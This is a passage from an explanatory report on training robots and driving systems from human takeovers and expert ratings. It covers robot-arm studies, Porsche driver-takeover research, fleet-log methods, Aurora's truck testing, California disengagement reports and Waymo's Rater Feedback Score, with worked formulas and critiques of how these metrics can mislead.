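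The researchers compared four methods on five tasks with a real robot arm, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. The success rates come from tests after training, and the last column shows how much of the training a person controlled.

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
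| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene++ almost eliminated human control, but the policy still had help for 56% of its training steps, about as much as with HIL-SERL. Most of that help came from software. When the researchers removed the task program, the policy failed completely on both tasks they checked. Some of the human contribution had therefore moved from the teleoperator to whoever wrote the program. That is useful if operators' time is scarce, but a task program can contain only what its author can state.

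AutoSERL, which builds its automatic help from a single demonstration, is a clearer example of a method where less human control came with a lower success rate. In a task that involved moving a ring, a person controlled 17% of its training steps, compared with 39% for HIL-SERL. Its final policy succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 83% for HIL-SERL.

Takeovers can also become less frequent when the robot has not changed. Suppose a robot makes ten serious mistakes in 100 runs and an operator who watches only that robot catches all ten. If the same operator has to watch four robots, they may catch only five of the ten. The takeover rate halves, and five mistakes go uncorrected. Easier work or a more tolerant operator would also lower the rate. *Physical AI* warns that although fewer interventions may reduce costs, withholding help the robot needs can harm safety or stop it from finishing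 the task.

Lin and colleagues' own study provides better evidence of growing independence. On the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training. This rise is convincing because the policy's success in separate tests without help also rose, from zero to 88%.

### Recording a rescued run

When a run succeeds after an operator takes over, the robot and the operator achieved the result together. If the log records only the result, the run looks like a success by the robot alone.

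Suppose a robot attempts a task 100 times. It finishes 60 runs alone, finishes 25 after a takeover, and fails the other 15 without one. The completion rate is 85%, but the robot succeeded alone in only 60% of runs. It might have completed some of the 25 rescued runs without help, so its success rate on those 100 runs without takeovers would have been between 60% and 85%. If the log doesn't record which runs had help, no analysis of it can narrow that range much.

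The same mistake can affect training. RECAP may keep all of a corrected run, including the part before the takeover, and its value function learns from how such runs ended. If a teleoperator always recovers a dropped coffee holder within 300 steps, the value function may learn that a drop delays the task by up to 300 steps, although it would end the attempt without the teleoperator. Developers could avoid this by treating the takeover as the end of the robot's run and storing the correction as a separate run.

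Yu and colleagues label every moment of a run by whether the policy or a person chose the action. They train only on stretches in which the person was in control throughout, and discard the start of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. They also log which version of the policy was running. Takeover logs in other occupations should include at least this information, the reason for the takeover, and any help from other software. They should also include the time a person spends on resets between runs, which are a smaller form of help.

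To find out what the robot can do alone, developers need separate tests in which nobody steps in, as in Yu and colleagues' study. If that would be unsafe, they should count any run with a takeover as one the robot did not complete alone, even if the operator was being cautious. This may make the robot look somewhat worse than it is, but it doesn't reward an operator for waiting too long.

The log should also record who took over and what they know about the work. Apart from the surgeons who gave demonstrations for SRT-H, the people who controlled the robots in these trials were people whose skill was in operating them. A developer who wants a nurse's judgment could have the nurse decide when the robot should stop and a teleoperator make the correction. RLIF's training signal requires only the nurse's decision. The log would have to record the decision and the correction separately, because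 only the timing of the takeover would be evidence of nursing judgment.

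## Takeovers on the road: fleet logs, driver studies and truck testing

On public roads, the person who takes over is usually a driver who isn't trying to teach the car anything. Carmakers can record these takeovers across a whole fleet, which gives them far more examples than a robotics laboratory could collect. But what the car should learn depends on why the driver acted, and the logs usually show only what the driver did with the wheel and pedals.

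### Why drivers take over

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers to say aloud why they took over. Earlier researchers had mostly guessed at the reasons from video and vehicle data. The participants were Porsche employees who each drove a test car to and from work for a week. The car controlled its own speed while the driver steered. It followed the vehicle ahead, kept to the speed limit, and slowed for bends and roundabouts, but it could not respond to red lights or give way to other traffic.

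After each takeover, the driver handed control back and described into a phone what they had done, where, why, and what they would have preferred. The researchers also counted changes to the car's set speed as takeovers. The 17 drivers with usable data made 3,335 takeovers in 4,334 kilometres, or about one every 1.7 minutes.

With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% of the takeovers were adjustments to suit the driver's preference. Another 27.7% dealt with traffic situations that the system was not built to handle, such as a red light. Only 12.3% were responses to wrong information, such as a vehicle the sensors had missed or a misread speed limit. The rest were accidental, unexplained or hard to classify.

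RLIF, which penalises the step before every takeover, would treat all of these as mistakes by the system.

Many of the preferences were also ones a developer should not teach. About a quarter of all takeovers were speed changes on straight roads, and in roughly 85% of those the driver wanted to exceed the legal limit. A truck driver who changes speed may be judging the load or the road surface, or may be running late, and the pedal record could look the same either way. A brief spoken explanation after the takeover would often identify the reason.

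The drivers' preferences also differed. Six of the 17 made over 80% of the takeovers in which the driver braked later than the car for a lower speed limit. A car trained on everyone's takeovers would also brake later for the other 11, who mostly seemed content with the original timing.

Thirteen drivers in the study also said they were satisfied with the system in situations where they had not intervened, three were neutral and one was dissatisfied. This gives some support to Expert Intervention Learning, which counts driving without intervention as good enough. But these drivers had to watch the road throughout and could correct the car with a tap of the pedal, so the same may not hold for less attentive supervisors.

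Drivers who took over more often tended to be less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60). The link was clear for takeovers in situations the system was meant to handle. It was weaker for other takeovers and could be due to chance. Drivers may have been more forgiving when the car failed at something it wasn't meant to do. These estimates are rough because they come from 17 people at one company.

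Schwager (2026) used the same recordings in his dissertation, *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, to look for general rules that would satisfy each driver, such as taking bends a little faster. He rarely found any, because individual drivers were too inconsistent. A driver might speed up in the same few bends every day but not in similar ones. The drivers may have been responding to something the recordings missed, such as how far ahead they could see. Schwager therefore proposed changing the car's speed only at the places where a driver keeps intervening.

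### Learning one driver's taste

*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* tested a version of the Porsche system that learns in this way. The researchers had 43 regular users of driver assistance drive the same 4.5-kilometre country road repeatedly in a simulator with a moving platform.

The system assumes that people correct late and then overdo it. To deal with the lateness, it stretches each pedal correction backwards along the road:

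new position = old position − 0.5 × (end of correction − old position)

If a driver presses the accelerator from the 200-metre mark to the 260-metre mark, the stretched correction starts at 200 − 0.5 × 60 = 170 metres and still ends at 260. The start can move back by at most three seconds of driving, so a long correction does not overwrite too much of the earlier driving. The system also adjusts the speeds so the stretched correction joins smoothly onto the driving before it.

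To deal with the overreaction, the system averages the driver's speed with its own. If it would have driven at 70 km/h and the driver went at 80, it chooses 75 on the next lap. If the driver raises the speed to 80 again, it chooses 77.5 on the following lap. It copies changes to the set speed without averaging them, since a driver who picks a number presumably wants that exact speed.

Participants first drove three laps with the ordinary system, two in which they could intervene and one in which they could not. They then did the same with the learning version, which had already learned from their second lap and updated itself after each new lap. The share of driving time under any intervention fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5; 34 people rated the learning version higher and six rated it lower. Several people liked its speeds better but gave it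 a lower overall rating because it drove faster or slower than the number on the display and they did not know why.

All participants drove the ordinary system first, because the learning version needed their corrections as a starting point. This meant they had more practice with the simulator and the road by the time they tried the learning version. The researchers had also told them that the systems adapted to their preferences in some way, which may have made it more annoying when the ordinary one didn't adapt.

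Intervention time also fell partly because of how it was measured. With the ordinary system, a driver who wanted to go 5 km/h faster had to request it again on every lap, and the researchers counted the whole stretch as an intervention. The learning version stored the request, and the researchers then counted only new ones. Storing such requests is useful, but the result does not show that the system could predict what the same driver would want on an unfamiliar road.

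The system learned from every input, including accidental ones, which the affected drivers found irritating and hard to undo. It could handle everything on the simulated road, so the researchers could treat every deliberate takeover as a matter of preference. On a real road, software would first have to sort takeovers by reason. Schwager trained a classifier to do this using the commuters' spoken explanations. The system could also wait to learn from a correction until a driver has made it on several trips.

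This approach is attractive because it learns how people want the car to drive, which Basu and colleagues had found can differ from how they drive themselves.

### Moving late corrections earlier

To improve one driving model for everybody, a carmaker needs a method that works without spoken explanations. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Improving While Deployed*, using 11,162 recorded takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars steered and controlled their own speed while a driver or safety tester supervised and could take over. About 36% of the raw logs involved navigation, such as missing a right turn, 34% involved lane changes and 22% involved avoiding obstacles.

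Ten times a second, the car's driving model proposes 32 trajectories for the next six seconds and follows the start of the one it rates highest. In ordinary imitation learning, the training target at each moment is the trajectory the car actually took over the next six seconds. Four seconds before a driver takes over and swerves round a pedestrian, that target consists of four seconds of the car's mistake followed by two seconds of the driver's late correction. A model that copies it learns to make the same mistake and then swerve late.

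Ren and colleagues therefore built a set of alternatives for each moment. Five of them move the driver's correction earlier, by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. For a two-second shift, the researchers took the path the car drove from two seconds later onwards and moved its start back to the car's present position. If the driver began to swerve after three seconds, the shifted path swerves after one second. They discarded any shifted path whose starting speed or heading was very different from the car's own.

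Some shifted paths go badly wrong because shifting the driver's steering does not move the bend in the road. On a sharply curved ramp, for example, a path that turns too early can leave the road. The takeover may also have been needless. For these cases, the set includes the model's own 32 trajectories and three random variations on each. With the recorded path, the set has 134 candidates.

A separate neural network, the scorer, then learns to rank the candidates from the car's view of the scene. In ordinary driving, and while a person is in control, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the path the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson gets only a tenth of its usual weight, and the scorer receives a penalty for rating the recorded path too highly:

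penalty = ln(1 + exp(score of recorded path − average score of alternatives))

The penalty is 1.31 if the recorded path scores one point above the alternatives and 0.31 if it scores one point below. This is another form of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the recorded path loses a comparison against the alternatives as a group. The formula does not imply that any particular alternative was better, because nobody saw what would have happened if the car had followed one.

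Finally, the researchers retrained the part of the driving model that plans trajectories, replacing a recorded target only if a takeover followed within six seconds and the best candidate outscored the recorded path by more than 0.1. This changed about a third of the targets in those six-second windows. When they dropped both conditions and replaced more than three quarters, the model did slightly worse.

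Ren and colleagues tested the result on 587 scenes rebuilt from takeovers they had kept out of training. The reconstruction can produce the camera and laser images the car would receive from a new position, so the test was closed-loop, meaning the car's actions changed what it met next. The percentages are the share of scenes of each type that the car got through.

| Type of scene | Original model | Direct imitation | Revised targets |
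|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All scenes | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Direct imitation helped overall, since the logs contain plenty of competent human driving after the takeover. It did not help when another vehicle cut in or when the car had to pass an obstacle, and may have made the car slightly worse at both. Copying late corrections should help least when someone cuts in, because a late response is then often as bad as none. The obstacle and left-turn figures come from only about 50 scenes each.

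The timing of the corrections seems to have mattered a great deal. With only the half-second shift, success was about 75%, and adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it by less than a point. When the researchers also added shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds, it reached 81%. This suggests that drivers often corrected the car two seconds or more after the best moment, although the sudden jump may be partly due to chance. Without the random variations, success fell to 73%.

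The scorer still falls well short of expert judgment. On ordinary expert driving with no takeovers, its preferred path was on average 1.6 metres from the one the driver took, although a candidate only 0.3 metres away was available. Picking at random gave an error of 5 metres. The results also do not separate the drivers' takeovers from the safety testers', so it is unclear whose taught the car more.

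The other road users in the rebuilt scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. If the car braked earlier than in the original recording, the vehicle behind did not slow down, and a driver who would have made room for it did not. The test therefore provides little evidence about how drivers respond to each other during a merge, where much of an experienced driver's judgment lies.

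A run counted as a success if it passed automatic checks, mainly for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, so a clumsy manoeuvre that hit nothing could pass. Every scene came from a takeover, so the test would not reveal new faults in other situations, such as braking for harmless pedestrians. A stronger test would put the retrained model back on the road, on the same routes as the old one, and compare how often and why attentive drivers take over from each.

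### Takeovers by a program

Other studies of takeovers in driving involve no human drivers. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, blame the scarcity of research on a lack of openly available takeover data. Their simulated expert was PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that drives in the CARLA simulator. It needs no cameras because the simulator gives it the exact position and speed of everything around it.

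The program PDM-Lite ran alongside the driving model and took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its own steering differed sharply from the model's. The model then learned to copy PDM-Lite's actions and to prefer them to its own. After several rounds of this, the model's driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions, rose from 61.8 to 71.4 out of 100. The share of routes it completed on time without a violation rose from 25% to 41%.

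After one round, copying alone raised the score by 1.8 points, preferences alone by 1.6, and both together by 4.0. Cai and colleagues also found that the two work best together.

But *TakeAD* assumes that the expert's action is always better than the model's. That assumption is much safer when the expert is a program with perfect information than when it is a human driver who may be tired. When Ren and colleagues trained their scorer on real takeovers with a similar assumption, the success rate was 76%, compared with 81% for their own method.

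Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, also used PDM-Lite as the simulated expert. Their system, TakeVLA, generates a short statement of what it should do and why before it acts. The expert took over when a collision was a second away, when the car failed to slow behind another vehicle, or when it got stuck in traffic.

Nobody knows what the expert would have done in the second before a takeover, because the expert was not yet in control, so Gao and colleagues labelled that second in words instead. A label might be to stop now to avoid a collision, where the program's standard wording was to slow down and stay behind the vehicle ahead. These early labels raised the driving score by only about half a point, but the average time to a possible collision grew from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. The system then practised in simplified reconstructions of the takeovers, with rewards for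 avoiding collisions and staying close to the expert's path. After three rounds, its score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7.

Gao and colleagues write that they chose a program because it was consistent and could supply takeovers on a large scale. It produced about 40,000 samples per round. It also never took over out of impatience, which was the reason for the largest group of takeovers in the Porsche study. The results show what a model can learn from prompt, well-founded takeovers, and a developer using real fleet logs should expect worse results. According to Ren and colleagues, another system, CoReVLA, learned from human drivers who took over in a simulator, so its data at least reflects human timing.

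The verbal labels could also work well with skilled operators. A truck driver could say "he's going to pull out" just after taking over, and the developer could attach that comment to the data from the seconds before the takeover. The driver would then supply the cue as well as the correction. The Porsche commuters did something similar about 20 times per trip.

### Truck drivers who taught the truck

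At least one developer of driverless trucks has learned from professional drivers' takeovers. In NPR's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers*, A.J. Jenkins describes working for Aurora, an American company that builds self-driving systems for trucks. Jenkins was a longtime truck driver who had also taught people for their commercial licence. At first he just drove while the truck's sensors recorded the road and his actions. "They took the logs of me driving, and other drivers as well," he said, and Aurora used the data to build its software.

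Later, the truck drove itself while Jenkins held his hands over the wheel, ready to correct it. A colleague in the right-hand seat watched what the system was detecting. The colleague can often tell whether the truck failed to detect a hazard or detected it and responded badly, information that was missing from the Chinese logs and that a safety driver alone would have to guess.

Trucking Dive, a trade publication, found similar two-person crews at Aurora and its rival Kodiak in 2024. Kodiak's safety driver, Robert Roland, was a third-generation trucker. On a demonstration ride near Dallas, his hands hovered over the wheel while the truck merged into dense traffic and slowed for a car stopped on the hard shoulder.

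Jenkins remembers that the early truck weaved within its lane, which embarrassed him because other drivers might think he was a rookie. A software update fixed this. NPR does not describe how Aurora turned his takeovers into training data, or how much they contributed to that update or any other. His account is good evidence that a company wanted truckers' corrections, but it doesn't show how much of their judgment reached the software. None of the takeover experiments above used truck drivers, so their success rates are little guide to how useful a trucker's corrections are.

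Some of what truckers value would rarely show up as a takeover. Aaron Isaacs, a Californian truck driver whom NPR interviewed, gives extra room to drivers who are looking at their phones. He considers anticipating other people a big part of the job and doubts that a computer can do it. If an automated truck left too little room and nothing happened, a safety driver might well not take over. To capture that judgment, Aurora would have to record people like Isaacs driving, or ask them afterwards how much room the truck should have left.

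When NPR rode along in 2025, Jenkins was an observer who no longer expected to drive. Aurora said its trucks had by then covered more than 100,000 miles with observers aboard and no human intervention. According to a Chinese financial news brief, CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), Aurora's new trucks can run without an observer and serve ten routes across the southern United States. The truck makers PACCAR and Volvo had yet to approve driving without an observer. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, puts Aurora's total at 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 and mentions an agreement with one haulage company for 500 trucks.

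A truck with nobody aboard produces no takeovers unless someone can steer it remotely, and Aurora's president, Ossa Fisher, told NPR that not even the company's own staff can do that. Aurora can still collect takeovers from trucks that carry a safety driver. For trucks without one, it would need people to judge recordings, much as Waymo has had people rate possible trajectories.

### Disengagement reports

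Truck tests in California will keep producing takeovers for a while, because a safety driver must stay behind the wheel. The state lifted its ban on testing heavy autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, and *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits that August. The Teamsters union has asked a court to repeal the rules that allow the testing, so the permits may not last.

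The best-known public figures on takeovers also come from the state. Under the car-testing rules in force before April 2026, companies had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles a yearly report of their *disengagements*, the times when the automated mode switched off because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take control for safety. Companies reported the miles driven and, for each disengagement, the date, the type of road, who or what had ended the automated driving, and a short description of the cause. Comparisons between reports from before and after April 2026 need to account for the definition used in each, because a new definition can change the count even when the vehicles have not changed.

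Journalists and investors often ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement, but each company judged for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Suppose two companies test identical trucks for 100,000 miles each, and the drivers in each fleet take over 50 times. One company reports all 50, or one every 2,000 miles. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, concludes that 40 of them were unnecessary, and reports the remaining 10, or one every 10,000 miles, which makes its trucks look five times better.

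Companies also test on different roads and give their drivers different instructions. A truck on an empty desert motorway meets fewer problems in a thousand miles than a car in central San Francisco does in ten, and a company that tells its drivers to step in at the slightest doubt will report more takeovers than one that lets the system try to recover. If managers treat fewer takeovers as a sign of progress, drivers may start to wait longer before stepping in, which makes the tests more dangerous.

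Even an accurate count of every takeover would reveal little about how good a system is. Porsche's commuters took over about every 1.3 kilometres, yet nine of the 17 were satisfied with the system and only two were dissatisfied. A count is more informative when one company tracks it over time, keeps the routes and instructions the same, and records the reason for each takeover.

The reports are also of little use as training data, because a line of text about an unexpected lane change includes neither the sensor recording nor the driver's correction. A developer could still use the descriptions to choose test situations and ask experienced drivers how a truck should handle them.

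## Expert ratings and comparisons as reward and test data

Developers can ask a driver to rate both a clumsy merge and an excellent one, which captures a difference that takeovers don't show if the driver interrupts neither. Raters can also judge paths that no vehicle has driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has built a public test for driving systems based on such ratings.

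### How Waymo's raters score a path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 20-second recordings of rare events, such as a flock of birds in the road or a falling scooter. Waymo found them by searching its driving logs with automatic rules and having people check the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the rules kept about 0.1% of the distance, and the human check cut that to 0.03%. Waymo's competition page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit those figures and is probably an error.

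A system taking the test receives images from the car's cameras, the car's recent movement, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It must plan where the car should be over the next five seconds. Developers can train on 2,037 of the recordings and check their progress on another 479, the validation set. The remaining 1,505 are for the final test. Waymo has published ratings only for the validation set.

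The raters first watch the whole recording and work out what the right decision was. They then pick the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible to the cameras. Their instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking.

This choice excludes much of what Stahl and colleagues call anticipation, because a driver who would have slowed two seconds before the critical moment cannot show that in these ratings.

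Next, a prediction model generates up to 64 paths the car could take from that moment. Software sorts them by features such as speed and lane changes, then keeps a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three, at least one of which must be a good response. Raters cannot draw their own paths, so the ratings will not include what an expert would have done if the model never generated it.

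Each of the three paths starts with 10 points and loses some for every fault:

| Criterion | Typical fault | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Braking suddenly or without need | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating or changing lanes for no reason | 1 |

Raters may deduct more when a path has several faults at once. They need that freedom because the fixed deductions alone give odd results. A path with a near miss would score 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates. A path that is both unsafe and illegal would score 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path.

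The raters also know what happened next, because their software shows the full 20 seconds and lets them move back and forth to check whether a path would have hit anyone. This makes collisions easier to spot, but drivers have to act without knowing whether a pedestrian will step out. A rater who has seen the pedestrian stay on the kerb can find a cautious path needlessly slow.

### From three ratings to one score

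A system's plan will rarely match any of the three rated paths exactly. Waymo's *Rater Feedback Score* therefore gives the plan the rating of a path it stays close to, and reduces the rating if it strays too far. The formula compares positions at three seconds and at five seconds:

score = rating × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here m is the plan's error divided by the permitted error, using the larger of the ratios for distance along the road and distance to the side. If m is 1 or less, the plan gets the full rating.

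When the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the permitted error after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side. After five seconds it is 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres. At lower speeds, Waymo multiplies these tolerances by a scale that depends on the starting speed v:

scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4)

Below 1.4 metres per second the scale stays at 0.5.

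If a rater gave 9 points to a path that starts at 6.2 metres per second, the scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8/9.6 = 0.75, so the permitted sideways error at five seconds is 1.8 × 0.75 = 1.35 metres. A system's plan matches the path at three seconds and scores 9 there. At five seconds it is 1.62 metres to the left of the path, so m is 1.62/1.35 = 1.2 and the score is 9 × 0.1^0.2, or about 5.7. The plan's score is the average of the two, about 7.3, unless either of the other two rated paths gives it a higher score.

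According to Xu and colleagues, the plan gets the highest score that any of the three paths would give it. According to Waymo's competition page, the plan is instead matched to the closest path, which can give a different score when the plan lies near both a good path and a bad one. No plan scores below 4. Waymo averages the scores within each of 11 types of scenario, such as construction or cyclists, then averages the 11 results.

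Because the minimum score is 4, the scores don't show how badly a plan fails. A car that turns right when every rated path turns left gets 4, and so does a car that drives into a crowd. Average scores also don't show how often a system fails. A system that scores 9 in 70% of scenes and 4 in the other 30% averages 7.5, the same as a system that scores 7.5 in every scene.

### What the score can detect

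A system can do fairly well on this test without seeing the road. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small network given only the car's own motion scored 7.41 on the hidden test. Waymo's baseline, a simplified planner built on Google's Gemini Flash model, scored 7.53. It probably helps the small network that the car is mostly going straight, that the car has often begun to respond by the critical moment, and that the test's tolerances are generous.

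The tolerance along the road is four times the sideways tolerance, because distance estimates from cameras are inaccurate. On a motorway, a driver who lifts off the accelerator might slow by 0.5 metres per second every second. The car would be 2.25 metres behind its constant-speed position after three seconds and 6.25 metres behind after five. Both gaps are within the tolerance. Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a path that slows early and 8 to one that doesn't. A plan that keeps a constant speed would still score 10 under the paper's formula, because it is close enough to the better path, so the score loses the distinction the rater made.

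Even so, the rater score is better than the measure most driving tests use, *average distance error*, which is the average gap between the planned path and a single reference path. In long-tail situations, several paths may be reasonable, and a plan halfway between two of them may be dangerous despite its small error. Xu and colleagues compared the two measures for 19 systems and found that smaller errors were only loosely associated with higher rater scores. For example, HMVLM had a larger error than many other systems but ranked near the top on rater score. The reference path on Waymo's leaderboard is the one raters scored highest, so even closeness to the experts' favourite path was a weak guide to how they would rate a plan.

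The supplementary material to *WOD-E2E* (2026) describes a simulator test in which the car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. The researchers measured collisions, progress, and whether the car left the road or its route. The raters' favourite was also the best path by these measures 82% of the time. Choosing by distance error identified the best path 51% of the time, compared with about a third for a random choice among three.

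This is good evidence that the ratings reflect more than taste. But the raters were marking paths down for collisions and slow progress, so some agreement was to be expected. The car also followed the rated paths exactly, so the check did not test how well the formula scores plans that lie between them.

### Training on the score

Rowe and colleagues used a small number of ratings to train Poutine, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that writes out its planned path as text. Poutine first trained on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare events, after which it scored 7.91 on the hidden test. The researchers then trained it further on the 479 rated recordings in the validation set, using the Rater Feedback Score as the reward.

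For each recording, the model proposes eight plans, and the formula scores each one. Training makes the plans that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on this number:

advantage = (plan's score − group average) / spread of the group's scores

The spread is the standard deviation. If four plans score 9, 7, 7 and 5, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4.

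The final system scored 7.99 and came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. An earlier project that Rowe and colleagues cite needed 78,000 labelled frames to bring planned paths closer to human preferences. A small number of expert ratings may therefore be enough to improve a system that can already drive, which matters if each rating takes a skilled operator several minutes.

But the gain was only 0.08 points, and training on the ratings made Poutine worse in three of the 11 types of scenario, including construction zones. In "Spotlight", the especially difficult scenes that Waymo picked out by hand, its score fell from 7.04 to 6.89. A system trained on a few hundred ratings may learn what raters like in common situations but get worse in rare ones.

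Before it learned from any ratings, Poutine scored 7.91, already ahead of AutoVLA, a similar system that used distance error as its reward and scored 7.56. The choice of reward can therefore explain only a small part of Poutine's lead, although Xu and colleagues credit it for much of the difference.

In *NORD*, Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in the training method. If four plans score 7.1, 7, 7 and 6.9, dividing by the spread of the scores gives them the same advantages as the plans that scored 9, 7, 7 and 5. The system then learns as much from a trivial difference as from a large one. Scenes in which some plans succeed and others fail badly should teach the system the most, but dividing by their large spread weakens their effect on training.

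Rawal and colleagues removed the division. Their system's score then rose from 76.7 to 85.6 out of 100 on another driving test, which grades plans by automatic rules. When they kept the division, it reached 77.2. With about 450 rated samples and far less driving data than Poutine used, the system scored 7.71 on Waymo's hidden test.

### When the test becomes the target

Poutine was not trained on the recordings in the hidden test. But it was trained with the same formula as the test, applied to ratings made under the same rubric, so it could learn any quirks that the two sets of ratings share.

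The formula could give a high score to an unsafe compromise between a faster path and a slower one. Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 40 km/h, and raters gave 9 points to a path that crosses ahead of another vehicle and ends 40 metres further on, and 8 points to one that slows and ends after 30 metres. A plan that ends after 35 metres is within the permitted error of both and could score 9, although it might put the car in the other vehicle's way. A system that is uncertain between the two paths could learn to produce such compromises. The formula also considers only the positions at three and five seconds, so a jerky plan can score as well as a smooth one.

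Developers can also adapt to a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Waymo limits submissions to six every 30 days, which slows this but still allows more than 70 a year.

A better safeguard would be to ask experienced drivers who had no part in the original ratings to judge a sample of the system's own plans directly. The formula's tolerances would then not matter. If the system's score has risen since the last version but these drivers see no improvement, the system has probably learned to score well on the formula rather than to drive better.

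Waymo is not running a formal challenge in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards remain open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the highest published score, closely followed by *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Learned from the ratings? | Score on hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Network without cameras | No | 7.41 |
| Waymo's baseline | No | 7.53 |
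| NORD | Yes | 7.71 |
| Poutine, before training on ratings | No | 7.91 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| GGDriver | Yes | 8.11 |
| Seo and Joa's system | Yes | 8.14 |

The best system is only 0.73 points ahead of the network with no visual input, which is less than a rater deducts for braking sharply once without need. The systems also score close to the driving they learned from. Rowe and colleagues found that the paths Waymo's cars actually took, under a mix of manual and autonomous driving, score 8.13 on the validation set. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.30 on the 358 validation recordings they had kept out of training. A system that beats the recorded driving may be making better decisions, or it may be staying closer to the three paths that the raters happened to choose.

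Sun and colleagues' results suggest that much of the remaining progress lies in judging plans rather than producing them. GGDriver proposes 64 paths and uses a second network, trained on the Rater Feedback Score, to pick one. Giving the second network a close view of the parts of the image each path would cross raised the validation score from 7.87 to 8.02. Giving the same view only to the part that proposes paths raised it to 7.93.

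These scores don't show that a system can complete a drive, because the plans are never carried out. In a closed-loop simulator test, the same GGDriver design succeeded on 45% of short routes, well ahead of the other systems tested but far below what its place on Waymo's leaderboard might suggest.

### Reasons written after the fact

Several of these systems learn from explanations as well as paths. To train Poutine, Rowe and colleagues had a larger model write a short account of why the car had driven as it did. The larger model was given the path the car went on to take, so its accounts resemble the reasons that interviewers worry people invent after the fact. Poutine still scored higher on the validation set when trained with these accounts (8.12) than without them (7.94).

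When the model wrote out its reasons before each plan, however, the score slipped to 8.08. Seo and Joa tested a different model that always writes its reasoning first, and varied how strongly the reasoning influenced the plan. Doubling the influence lowered the score from 8.24 to 7.97. Adjusting it at each step of producing a plan gave the best result. Explanations thus seem more useful for teaching the model than for guiding it while it drives, roughly as Polanyi would have expected of a human driver.

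### How much judgment the rubric keeps

A driving instructor could write down all five of Waymo's criteria, but the rubric does not specify how late is too late or when braking is unnecessary. Raters have to decide that themselves. They also decide when the critical moment occurs, which path is best, and how much extra to deduct for a combination of faults. Tacit judgment can enter into each of these decisions.

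Much of it is then lost to rounding. Two merges that are both safe, legal, prompt and smooth get 10 points each, even if one would make an experienced driver uncomfortable. The criteria also leave out things that matter in particular jobs. For example, a truck driver might mark a path down because it would shift the load or leave too little room beside a driver who is looking at a phone, but the rubric covers neither fault.

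Xu and colleagues call the raters "expert labelers" and "trained human raters", but do not report whether any of them drove for a living, how many scored each recording, or how closely they agreed. The ratings are therefore evidence of what trained raters can teach a driving system, but those raters may not be skilled operators.

### Ratings from the cockpit

Test pilots have a much older rating scale that avoids some of these problems. George Cooper of NASA and Robert Harper of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory published it in 1969. The pilot flies a set task, such as holding a steady approach to a runway, then rates the aircraft's handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

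The pilot reaches the number through a series of questions:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If so, it is 1, 2 or 3.

The Cooper–Harper scale puts controllability first, so comfort cannot make up for a loss of control. Waymo's rubric allows that kind of trade-off. Pilots also use the Cooper–Harper scale to rate how hard they had to work to compensate for the aircraft's faults. Two aircraft might hold altitude equally well even though one needs constant small corrections. Only the pilot can feel that effort, so a rater watching a replay would probably miss it.

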